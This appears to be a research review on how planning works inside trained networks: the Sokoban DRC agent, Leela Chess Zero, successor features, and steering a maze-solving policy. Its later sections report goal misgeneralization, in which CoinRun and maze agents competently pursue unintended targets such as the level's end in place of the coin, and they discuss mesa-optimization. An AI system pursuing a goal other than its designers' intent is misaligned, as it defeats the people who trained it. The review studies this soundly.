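3. Channels that mark targets and obstacles add negative activation, which stops a path from running past the target or into a wall.
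4. At the box's square, the down and right channels inhibit each other, and each reinforces itself. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. By the sixth tick, "down" has won.

A simplified calculation shows how the last step breaks a tie. Suppose the "down" and "right" activations both start at 0.5. At each update, "down" becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half the old value of "right", and "right" becomes 1.4 times its old value minus half the old value of "down". After one update they are 0.50 and 0.45, and after four they are 0.76 and 0.08. The real weights are different, but the down channels still reinforce themselves slightly more than the right channels do, which breaks the tie between equal routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

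The extension kernels also prune bad paths, because they spread negative activations as well as positive ones. In one large level, a path growing back from the target reached a fork, continued along the straight branch, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation from the wall spread back along the branch and weakened it at the fork. The other branch then grew until it met the path from the box. When the experimenters made the activations near the wall positive, the network kept a plan that ran through the wall.

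They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at points where part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute part of the difference to the winner-takes-all mechanism, which also produces negative activations in short-term channels.

Once the network has a route for a box, other kernels copy that route into the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. Another set of channels picks out the move at the agent's current square and spreads it across the grid, where the network's final layers read it.

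### Removing memory and changing moves

To test whether path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues removed most of the memory from groups of channels. They replaced each group's activations with those the network would have produced if it had started afresh one observation earlier. This reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37.

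Removing the memory from a random 37 path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not by itself explain why they matter more. Long-term planning therefore depends mainly on the path channels, although the other channels contribute something. These others include 21 channels that the researchers could not label, some of which seem to matter on difficult levels.

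They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. The table below gives the success rates over 10,000 moves, with the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the experimenters edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels alone | 86.3% |
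| Agent-movement channels alone | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores reveal little about planning, because those channels carry a move the network has already chosen. The box-movement channels' score of 86.3% is better evidence of planning, since those channels hold the route itself. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was.

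### One activation with two jobs

A chess engine can list a move without evaluating it, because a separate function computes the score. The Sokoban network's path channels combine the two. An activation's channel and position specify a move, and its size determines whether that move is kept over the alternatives. Weakening the activation enough to make the network reject the move also removes the move from the plan.

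Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a value function because the activations spread evidence for or against a path along its length and determine which path the network chooses. Each activation corresponds to a square and a direction, much as a Q-value corresponds to a state and an action. But the path activations do not seem to estimate future reward, as Q-values do.

The clearest difference concerns route length. In training, the network gained 1 point for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for removing it, gained 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.1 at every step. Six extra pushes therefore add at least 0.6 to a route's step penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the values in the path channels don't reflect this penalty at all.

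The network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow one square at a time and a short path tends to connect first and then suppress the others. To separate speed from length, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both partly drawn. When each route had two squares left, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a stronger activation and the network chose it. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one.

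This example shows that a preference for short routes can come from a race between growing paths, without a stored score for length. It uses one specially constructed level with an artificial starting state, so it doesn't show how often the network makes such a mistake in ordinary play. Someone who wanted the network to favour long routes would have no penalty per step to edit in the path channels. They would have to change how paths grow or compete, which would also change how the network plans.

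The preference for straight routes works in a similar way. After pushing a box down, the agent needs two extra steps to get into position to push it right, so each turn reduces the reward. The network's turning kernels are weaker than its straight ones, which makes it favour routes with fewer turns. The weights that determine where a path can go next therefore also encode a preference among those options.

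### What the value head may be counting

The network also has an ordinary value head, which does have to account for the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that it counts the active squares in the path channels. If four boxes remain and the plan takes 30 steps, the undiscounted future reward is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. If the plan takes 40 steps, it is 10. A count of the squares on the agent's route would therefore provide most of the information needed to estimate the value.

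The probes from 2024 support this idea. A probe that used only each channel's average over the board explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variation in the value head's output, depending on the layer. A probe that used every square separately did only slightly better, at 97.7% to 99.7%. Averaging discards the positions of the active squares but keeps information about how many there are.

This evidence is still correlational. A direct test would add active squares to the path channels and check whether the value estimate falls by the expected amount. If the conjecture is right, the value head bases its estimate on the length of a plan the network has already formed, and the step cost affects that estimate but not the choice of route.

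### A value function, or a stronger plan?

The 2025 paper's title says the researchers found "a transition model and value function". The evidence is strong for the transition model, the part that represents what each move leads to. The extension kernels encode that pushing a box down puts it on the square below, and other weights prevent paths from crossing walls. Researchers can identify these weights and predict the effects of changing them.

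The argument for calling the activations a value function is that they help the network abandon dead ends and choose between routes, as an evaluation would. An experimenter can also make the network more likely to choose a route by adding activation along it. But Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 conference, where they say they found "sort of a value function".

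Plan and value are more accurately described as a single quantity. The network evaluates its plans, but no known part of it takes a finished plan and returns a score. This would also explain why the earlier search for separate plan values failed.

An experiment with larger boards supports the same conclusion. The network had trained on small boards, and it failed on a 40-by-40 version of the level with the fork because path activations fade with distance. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update its activations by 1.2, it solved the level. When they multiplied them by 1.4, it became stuck on a wrong path and could not backtrack. If a single activation both represents a path and sustains it against competing paths, strengthening it should help paths extend further and make bad ones harder to abandon. The result is not conclusive, because larger weights can make any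 recurrent network unstable, and activations elsewhere on the board did become chaotic.

The evidence leaves two ways the network could still contain a separate evaluation. First, each direction has between three and six box-movement channels, so one combination of them might track the route while another tracks its strength. Researchers could look for such combinations using the rotations and linear maps of Saha and colleagues. Second, some of the unlabelled channels seem to act as *heuristics*, strengthening or weakening particular paths. If researchers could change these channels without disturbing how paths grow, part of the network's evaluation would be separable.

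### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post from FAR AI, the research organisation where Taufeeque and colleagues work, called this network a mesa-optimizer before they had worked out its mechanism. The later paper repeats the claim and cites the planning process and the learned value function as evidence. It adds that the learned values differ from the training reward in harmless ways, such as leaving out the step cost.

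The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires both a search and an explicit objective. There is now a good case that the network searches, because it holds several partial routes at once, extends them and keeps the strongest.

It is less clear that the network represents its objective explicitly. Some channels mark the targets' locations, but the aim of bringing boxes to them is built into the kernels that start paths at the targets and stop paths when they arrive. So the network meets the definition only if an objective spread across its planning weights counts as explicitly represented.

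FAR AI's earlier paper *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network that can connect any two points in a maze, which makes it "technically a learned optimizer", but one with a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network can likewise handle new arrangements of targets, but its training only required it to push boxes onto them, so the argument from compression gives little reason to expect its goal to be replaceable.

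### Other networks and other shapes

The mechanism is not an accident of one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, including both short-term and long-term ones. All four had similar kernels for extending paths forwards and backwards, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels were imperfect, with an F1 score of 73.7% against the hand-made labels for the original network's box and agent channels. (F1 combines how many of the channels a method finds with how many of its labels are right.)

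The original network developed the winner-takes-all pattern, its basic way of choosing between paths, after about 19 million of the two billion training steps (just under 1%). The weights involved continued to grow after that.

All five networks share an architecture that suits this algorithm unusually well. Their activations have one position for each square of the board, and their kernels connect neighbouring squares. A push in Sokoban also affects only neighbouring squares, so a network can plan by passing activations from one square to the next. Guez and colleagues tested a recurrent network without the grid layout, and it solved only 74% of levels. A similar network did not improve with extra computation time.

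Recurrence seems less important for representing a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a ResNet, which has a grid layout but no memory. A probe predicted its box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, compared with 86.4% for the DRC network. The ResNet builds its plan across successive layers and starts again at every move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, but neither group traced the mechanism in as much detail as in the DRC network, so it is unclear whether ResNets also combine plan and value in one activation.

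Parts of the DRC network also remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box partway, switches to another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change which plan the network picks, in ways that don't correspond to the best route.

A transformer might learn a different algorithm because it can pass information directly between distant positions. A network trained on chess might too, because a queen move can affect squares across the whole board.

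## Does a chess network's evaluation agree with the move it chooses?

In Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, the value head and the policy head mostly agree on the same position, even when both are wrong. There is a clearer conflict between layers, as the middle layers often rank the winning move above a safer one and the last layer then reverses that order.

### Look-ahead without a tree search

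Leela combines a network with a tree search, but researchers have studied the network without the search. The version they examined most is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 *attention heads* move information between squares, and a *feed-forward* step then processes each square separately. The policy head and the value head share all 15 layers. The policy head scores a move using only the activations at the move's starting and ending squares.

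The network learned to predict the results of searches guided by an earlier network, and it reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess with no search of its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether it plays this well by considering future moves.

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles that have one winning line. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. To exclude positions that simple rules of thumb can handle, they kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't.

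In their first test, activation patching, they changed one detail of the board, choosing a change that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a drop of 1.88 lowers a probability from 50% to 13%.) Leaving out that square, the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

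The second test involved attention heads, including L12H12, which often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Its attention pattern is a table of 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the number for those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

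Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the third move from the network's activations and the first move's landing square. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Together, the three tests are good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions. But they cover only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't show that the network compares possible futures.

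### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The fifth move's landing square also affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe could find the seventh move's landing square, but with low accuracy.

The mechanism depends on the kind of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands on a different square, especially if that move gives checkmate. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. This pattern fits a collection of specialised routines better than one general search, and Cruz says the experiments can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

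Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network chose each of two good first moves with a probability of about one half. Patching the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to start the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines at once.

The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. Move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the others more likely. In puzzles where both lines began with the kind of sacrifice L12H12 responds to, that head appeared to process each line independently. The network might therefore score the two lines separately and compare them only when the policy head converts scores into probabilities.

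### Winning moves that disappear

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the *logit lens* to find which move the network ranks highest at each layer. The logit lens feeds activations from a middle layer to a network's output head. In their version, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used the policy head to convert what remained into move probabilities.

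Playing strength rose with depth, from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the output. The top-ranked move also changed between layers. In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice. The early layers ranked captures highest, layer 9 gave 49% to a check that loses the queen, and layer 12 gave 52% to a rook move. The sacrifice reached 49% in the second-to-last layer and 88% at the output.

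In other puzzles, the winning move ranked first in some earlier layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 that the weaker network also fails. In all of them, Leela gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves have been played. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, Leela chooses a quiet move instead.

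A winning move could also rank first in a middle layer by luck, since the network has many layers where this could happen. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

They also tested whether look-ahead was responsible for the correct answer in the earlier layer, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the winning move first. Cutting the link in L12H12 between the two landing squares displaced the winning move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut every other link in that head instead. When they cut the L12H12 link together with the corresponding link in L13H3, a second head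 that partly acts as a backup, the rate rose to 44.4%.

These percentages are lower bounds, because information can reach the first move's landing square by other routes. The network clearly looks ahead in many forgotten puzzles, but the experiments show the correct intermediate answer depending on look-ahead in fewer than half of the cases tested. In some of the rest, the network may have found the right move by using a rule of thumb that favours checks or captures.

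The network changes its move late. It ranks the winning move first after the second-to-last layer in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles, and still solves 63.4% of them after the last layer's attention step. The final feed-forward step then gets all of these wrong. That step can't move information between squares, so whatever it uses to demote the winning move or promote the safe one must already be present at the squares those moves involve.

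### A late preference for safety

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which separately scores features such as king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues had used the same scores in their probes of AlphaZero, and had also tried to predict its value output from such concepts. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

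Sandmann and colleagues measured something different, namely which features the move probabilities favour. They calculated how much each legal move would change a score, then averaged the changes using the probabilities at a given layer:

preference = Σ π(m) Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and Δc(m) is the resulting change in score c. Suppose a layer gives 75% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that worsens it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. In Leela, the earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

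They then *steered* the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations at every square. They used ordinary games to calculate which direction would most increase the final policy's preference for a given feature. The best intervention, applied after the second-to-last layer, made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it. On 10,000 general puzzles, this kind of steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random directions produced.

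This is strong evidence that the late preference can be changed, but weaker evidence that it is specifically about safety. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a general push towards forceful moves would also help. The same steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier correct answer to restore. It also gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues found that features more closely tied to forceful moves tended to steer better, but steering against concern for the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts.

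The late preference for safe play seems to come from a way of evaluating moves that usually works but fails on unusual sacrifices, rather than from a rival goal. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. In ordinary training positions, safe play is presumably often the best way to win. In about 93% of cases on solved puzzles, the last layer's probabilities were closer to the search's than the previous layer's were.

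### The value head, one move later

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The two heads can differ in this way without conflicting because the policy head chooses a move from the current position, while the value head evaluates the position after the move.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked the value head's predictions at the puzzle position itself. The table gives the averages for the player to move.

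| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In forgotten puzzles, the value head assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win until the correct move is played. So before that move, the policy head and the value head both miss the win.

The outputs of the policy and value heads are also consistent with each other. If a value function describes how well a policy will do, the value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose the move leading to each one. For forgotten puzzles, this average gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and that move contributes 12.8 of the 23.0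 percentage points. The value head's estimate is therefore about right for a player who usually misses the winning move. As with AlphaGo Zero, this agreement doesn't show that either head uses the other's output.

The probes show that the winning line is present in the trunk, from which the value head also takes its input. The value head's low estimate may have the same cause as the policy's mistake, since the final feed-forward step comes before both heads. Applying the value head to the activations just before that step would test this. If its estimate of winning were higher there, the final step would be altering both the choice of move and the assessment of the position.

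The tree search corrects the mistake by trying the move and evaluating the result. When limited to eight positions, the full engine plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 positions it does so in 99.1%.

A newer Leela network shows the same advantage on a smaller scale. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared two ways of playing with it. Choosing the policy head's top-ranked move gave an Elo rating of 2,374 and solved 93.5% of puzzles. Trying every legal move and choosing the one that led to the best value estimate gave 2,466 and 97.2%. The gap on puzzles was wider in an older Leela network with a different architecture, where the two methods solved 82.1% and 92.5%.

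The second method tests the value head together with one step of look-ahead from outside the network. It runs the network about 20 times per move, using the rules of chess to generate the position that each possible move leads to. The policy head doesn't get this look-ahead.

### When the heads contradict each other

The policy and value heads can also disagree about a single position. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, where the correct result of a position is known. In some positions the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training. AlphaZero's loss function has no term that requires the two heads to be consistent.

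Grupen and colleagues also proposed a measure of the disagreement. They converted the value estimates for the positions after each move into move probabilities q, by making q proportional to exp(value). They compared these with the probabilities p from AlphaZero's search:

disagreement = Σ p(m) ln(p(m)/q(m))

In Connect Four endgames chosen because the value head did badly on them, the average was 0.975. It fell to 0.425 when training used the value estimates to choose some moves and included transformed copies of positions, such as mirror images.

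However, the measure can be high even when the two heads agree. Suppose a Connect Four player has seven moves, one that wins (value 1) and six that lose (value −1). Even with perfect value estimates, q for the winning move is only e/(e + 6/e), or about 0.55. A policy that always plays the winning move then scores ln(1/0.55), or about 0.59, although both heads are right. This may help explain why, in tic-tac-toe, a version of AlphaZero trained from random positions scored high on disagreement despite having almost no large value errors. The cases in which one head picks a win and the other predicts a loss don't depend on this measure.

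### More than one evaluation

Leela's look-ahead and its late preference for safe moves are at least partly separable. The most successful steering acts after attention heads L12H12 and L13H3 have passed on their information, so it changes the chosen move without changing what those heads computed. The Sokoban network's path channels show no comparable separation. A double dissociation in Leela would also require that cutting the look-ahead links leave the preference for safe moves intact.

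Even then, look-ahead would still involve evaluation. The link in L12H12 may carry information to the first move's square about which move comes third, or about whether the line ends well. Cutting the link lowers the first move's probability either way. An experimenter could distinguish the two by comparing positions where the third move is the same but wins in one and loses in the other. If the information passing through the link depended mainly on the result, the head would be carrying an evaluation.

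Replacing the value head would leave much of Leela's evaluation in place, including the late preference for safety and any judgment in the look-ahead.

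## Can a network be given a new goal while its planning stays intact?

The most direct test of whether planning and values can be separated is retargeting, which means changing a network's goal and checking whether its existing skills now serve the new one. Retargeting works in systems designed with a separate place for the goal. In other networks, researchers have redirected behaviour by editing activations, but most of these edits seem to leave the goal unchanged and instead alter the plan the network follows or its representation of the target's location.

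### A goal with its own vector

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split a Q-value into a prediction and a set of weights. They assume that the reward at each step is φ · w, where φ lists what the agent encounters and w says how much each thing is worth. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they can be taken out of the sum of future rewards:

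Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The vector ψ contains the *successor features*, the discounted amount of each thing that the agent can expect to encounter after taking action a.

Suppose an agent at a junction can encounter food and water, and each vector lists food first, then water. The vector ψ is (0.9, 0.1) for going left and (0.2, 0.7) for going right.

| Action | Q if only food counts, w = (1, 0) | Q if only water counts, w = (0, 1) |
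|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Changing w makes the agent go right instead of left and leaves ψ unchanged. This is as clean as changing the label in Plaat's chess example.

However, ψ depends on what the agent does after its first step, and the agent learned ψ while following a policy suited to earlier goals. Suppose the left path leads to a fork, with food one way and water the other. An agent trained to find food always turns towards the food, so its ψ for going left contains little water. If it turned towards the water instead, ψ might be (0, 0.95), and going left would be worth 0.95 when only water counts. But the agent goes right for 0.7, because its new weights are applied to predictions that are still based on its behaviour under the old goal.

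To reduce this problem, Barreto and colleagues store a separate ψ for each of several policies, learned for different goals. Given a new w, the agent recalculates every Q-value and takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. If the predictions are exact, the result is at least as good as every stored policy. It falls short of the best possible policy by no more than

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

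where d is the distance from the new w to the nearest earlier one, φ_max is the largest size of φ, and ε is the largest error in the estimated Q-values. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 20, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the new goal moves away from the old ones.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where the rewards for three kinds of object changed with each of 250 tasks. Their agents collected more than twice as much reward per task as agents that reused old policies by a different method. The agents kept learning during each task, so this gain did not come only from swapping w. A closer test of swapping w used a simulated robot arm that received w directly. The arm trained on four of 12 target positions and also got better at reaching the other eight.

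Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested transfer with a single ψ in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. When they moved the goal by one square on a 10-by-10 grid, keeping the old ψ helped a lot. When they moved it to another corner, the agent failed to reach it within the 200-step limit, and it succeeded again only when a goal like the first one returned. Restarting with random exploration solved the problem, but the agent then had to adjust ψ to its new policy. Lehnert and colleagues concluded that an old ψ is only a starting point for finding a new policy. They did not test a stored set of policies, but the agent's failure with a single ψ shows why Barreto and colleagues need such a set.

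### One goal vector for policy and value

Successor features separate the goal from the value estimate. Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, extend the idea to the policy, so that one vector G, calculated from the goal g, controls both:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ Gₖ(g) qₖ(s, a)

action = Σ Gₖ(g) Yₖ(s)

Each qₖ is a component of the value estimate, and each Yₖ is a ready-made pattern of action. If G is (0.5, 0.5), the agent blends two patterns equally and evaluates the result with an equal blend of two value components.

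Capone and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the MuJoCo Ant, to walk in eight directions. The reward was its progress in the requested direction minus a small penalty for drifting sideways. They then froze the network and requested directions between the original eight, and the robot walked in them with a limited loss of performance. Using the same vector G for the policy and the value function caused no measurable loss compared with giving each its own. Altering G directly also changed the robot's speed, although training had rewarded only direction.

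The goal is replaceable here because the designers supplied it as an input and varied it during training, which is when the compression argument predicts a replaceable goal. But the result separates the goal from the skill of walking, and ties policy and value more closely together. It also provides little evidence about planning, because the robot blends existing patterns of movement with no evident need to compare possible futures, and every new goal lay between two that it had practised.

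### The same skill, a different target

Most networks have no such vector, but a network can still act skillfully while appearing to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

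Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In another task, they rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

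More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the training levels that expose a wrong goal can be too rare to correct it. A wrong goal that fails in one level out of 1,000 lowers the average reward by only about 0.1%, so training for a high average barely penalizes it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this and shows that training to minimize the worst-case shortfall avoids the problem.

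The researchers moved the coin and left the network unchanged. The same weights kept producing the same kind of behaviour, which no longer matched the designers' reward, but that reward was never part of the network. An agent with only the rule "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would pass through the levels in much the same way, and it would have no goal to replace. The result therefore doesn't show that these agents contain a planner and a separate goal that training got wrong.

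The formal definition of goal misgeneralization is also behavioural. Under it, a system counts as goal-directed if assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its path better than assuming that it follows fixed reactions. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on paths they generated themselves. One path, produced by a short script, led efficiently to the goal's former position, and their test gave it a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. They say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

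Their most useful result for separability concerns the actor and the critic, which shared a trunk. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent walked through it all 114 times. So the actor's apparent goal was to move right, while the critic's was to reach the wall. Editing the critic's target in the finished network would not have redirected the agent, because the policy head doesn't use the value head's output. (Training never showed the critic a position beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may come from the unfamiliar picture and not from any preference for walls.)

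### What an old goal leaves behind

A cruder way to give a network a new goal is to retrain it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. They tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

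The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent reaches object A before object B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

For pairs left out when they fitted the scores, this predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time.

After the second round of training, the agents still favoured colours and shapes from their first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the new goal's other feature much less. Training should have overwritten a single goal slot, so this looks more like the many influences that shard theory describes. The evidence is limited, though, because these agents' second-round mazes contained only the new goal. Keeping the old preference didn't hurt their performance there, so training was unlikely to remove it. The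 scores also describe behaviour and need not correspond to anything stored in the network.

### Editing the cheese's location

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to control a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

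Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time about whether the mouse would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the two routes split. An ideal route planner's choice would depend only on the number of steps, so the network's pursuit of cheese seems to depend partly on how close the cheese looks.

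A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese's location and replaced their activations with those from other mazes. This changed the network's most probable move where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

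They could also steer the mouse by setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, although it could make a wrong move and still arrive. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the corner still influenced the mouse's choices.

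When an edit worked, the mouse still found its way around the walls to the new location, so at least some of its navigation skill carried over. The experiments did not test whether the network compares routes before choosing one.

### A new goal or a new belief?

An edit can redirect an agent by changing its goal or by changing its belief about where the goal is. At the junction with food and water, for example, an agent that values only food goes left. If we change w to (0, 1), it goes right because it now values water. If we instead keep w and swap the predictions, so that ψ is (0.2, 0.7) for left and (0.9, 0.1) for right, it also goes right, but because it now expects food there.

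One move isn't enough to show whether an edit gave the agent a new goal or a false belief, but its choice at a second junction is, if the edit didn't change its predictions there. At that junction, the agent with the new goal heads for the water and the agent with the false belief heads for the food.

By this standard, the edits to the cheese channels change a belief. The edited activation marks a location, and the experimenter has to pick a new location for each maze. Retargeting a system this way would mean supplying a new false location in every situation. It also could not make the mouse seek a different kind of thing.

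Another of Mini and colleagues' edits looks more like a change of goal, but it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view. They subtracted the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved, the mouse pursued the cheese much less. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first, whereas a mouse that had lost interest in cheese would ignore it everywhere.

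A "top-right vector" is a better candidate for a change of goal. Mini and colleagues made it by comparing a maze with a version in which an open path reached further up into the corner. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and they suggest that it raises the "priority" of going there. It could equally make the network represent an open path to the corner, which would be another change of belief rather than of goal. If the vector simply controlled a priority, subtracting it should have made the corner less attractive, but it did not. However, adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both, so the network's two targets are at least partly separable.

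### Goals in a language model's prompt

People usually give a language model a new goal by writing it in the prompt. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through small grids drawn in text. The prompt showed the walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model could also fetch a key to open a door on the way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, the new goal in the prompt did not fully suppress an older tendency.

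Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many failures come from a false picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because some moves will match by chance when there are only four to choose from and often more than one is optimal. The reconstruction also misses things the model gets right. Even on the largest grids, about 61% of the moves that were suboptimal on the reconstructed grid were optimal on the real one.

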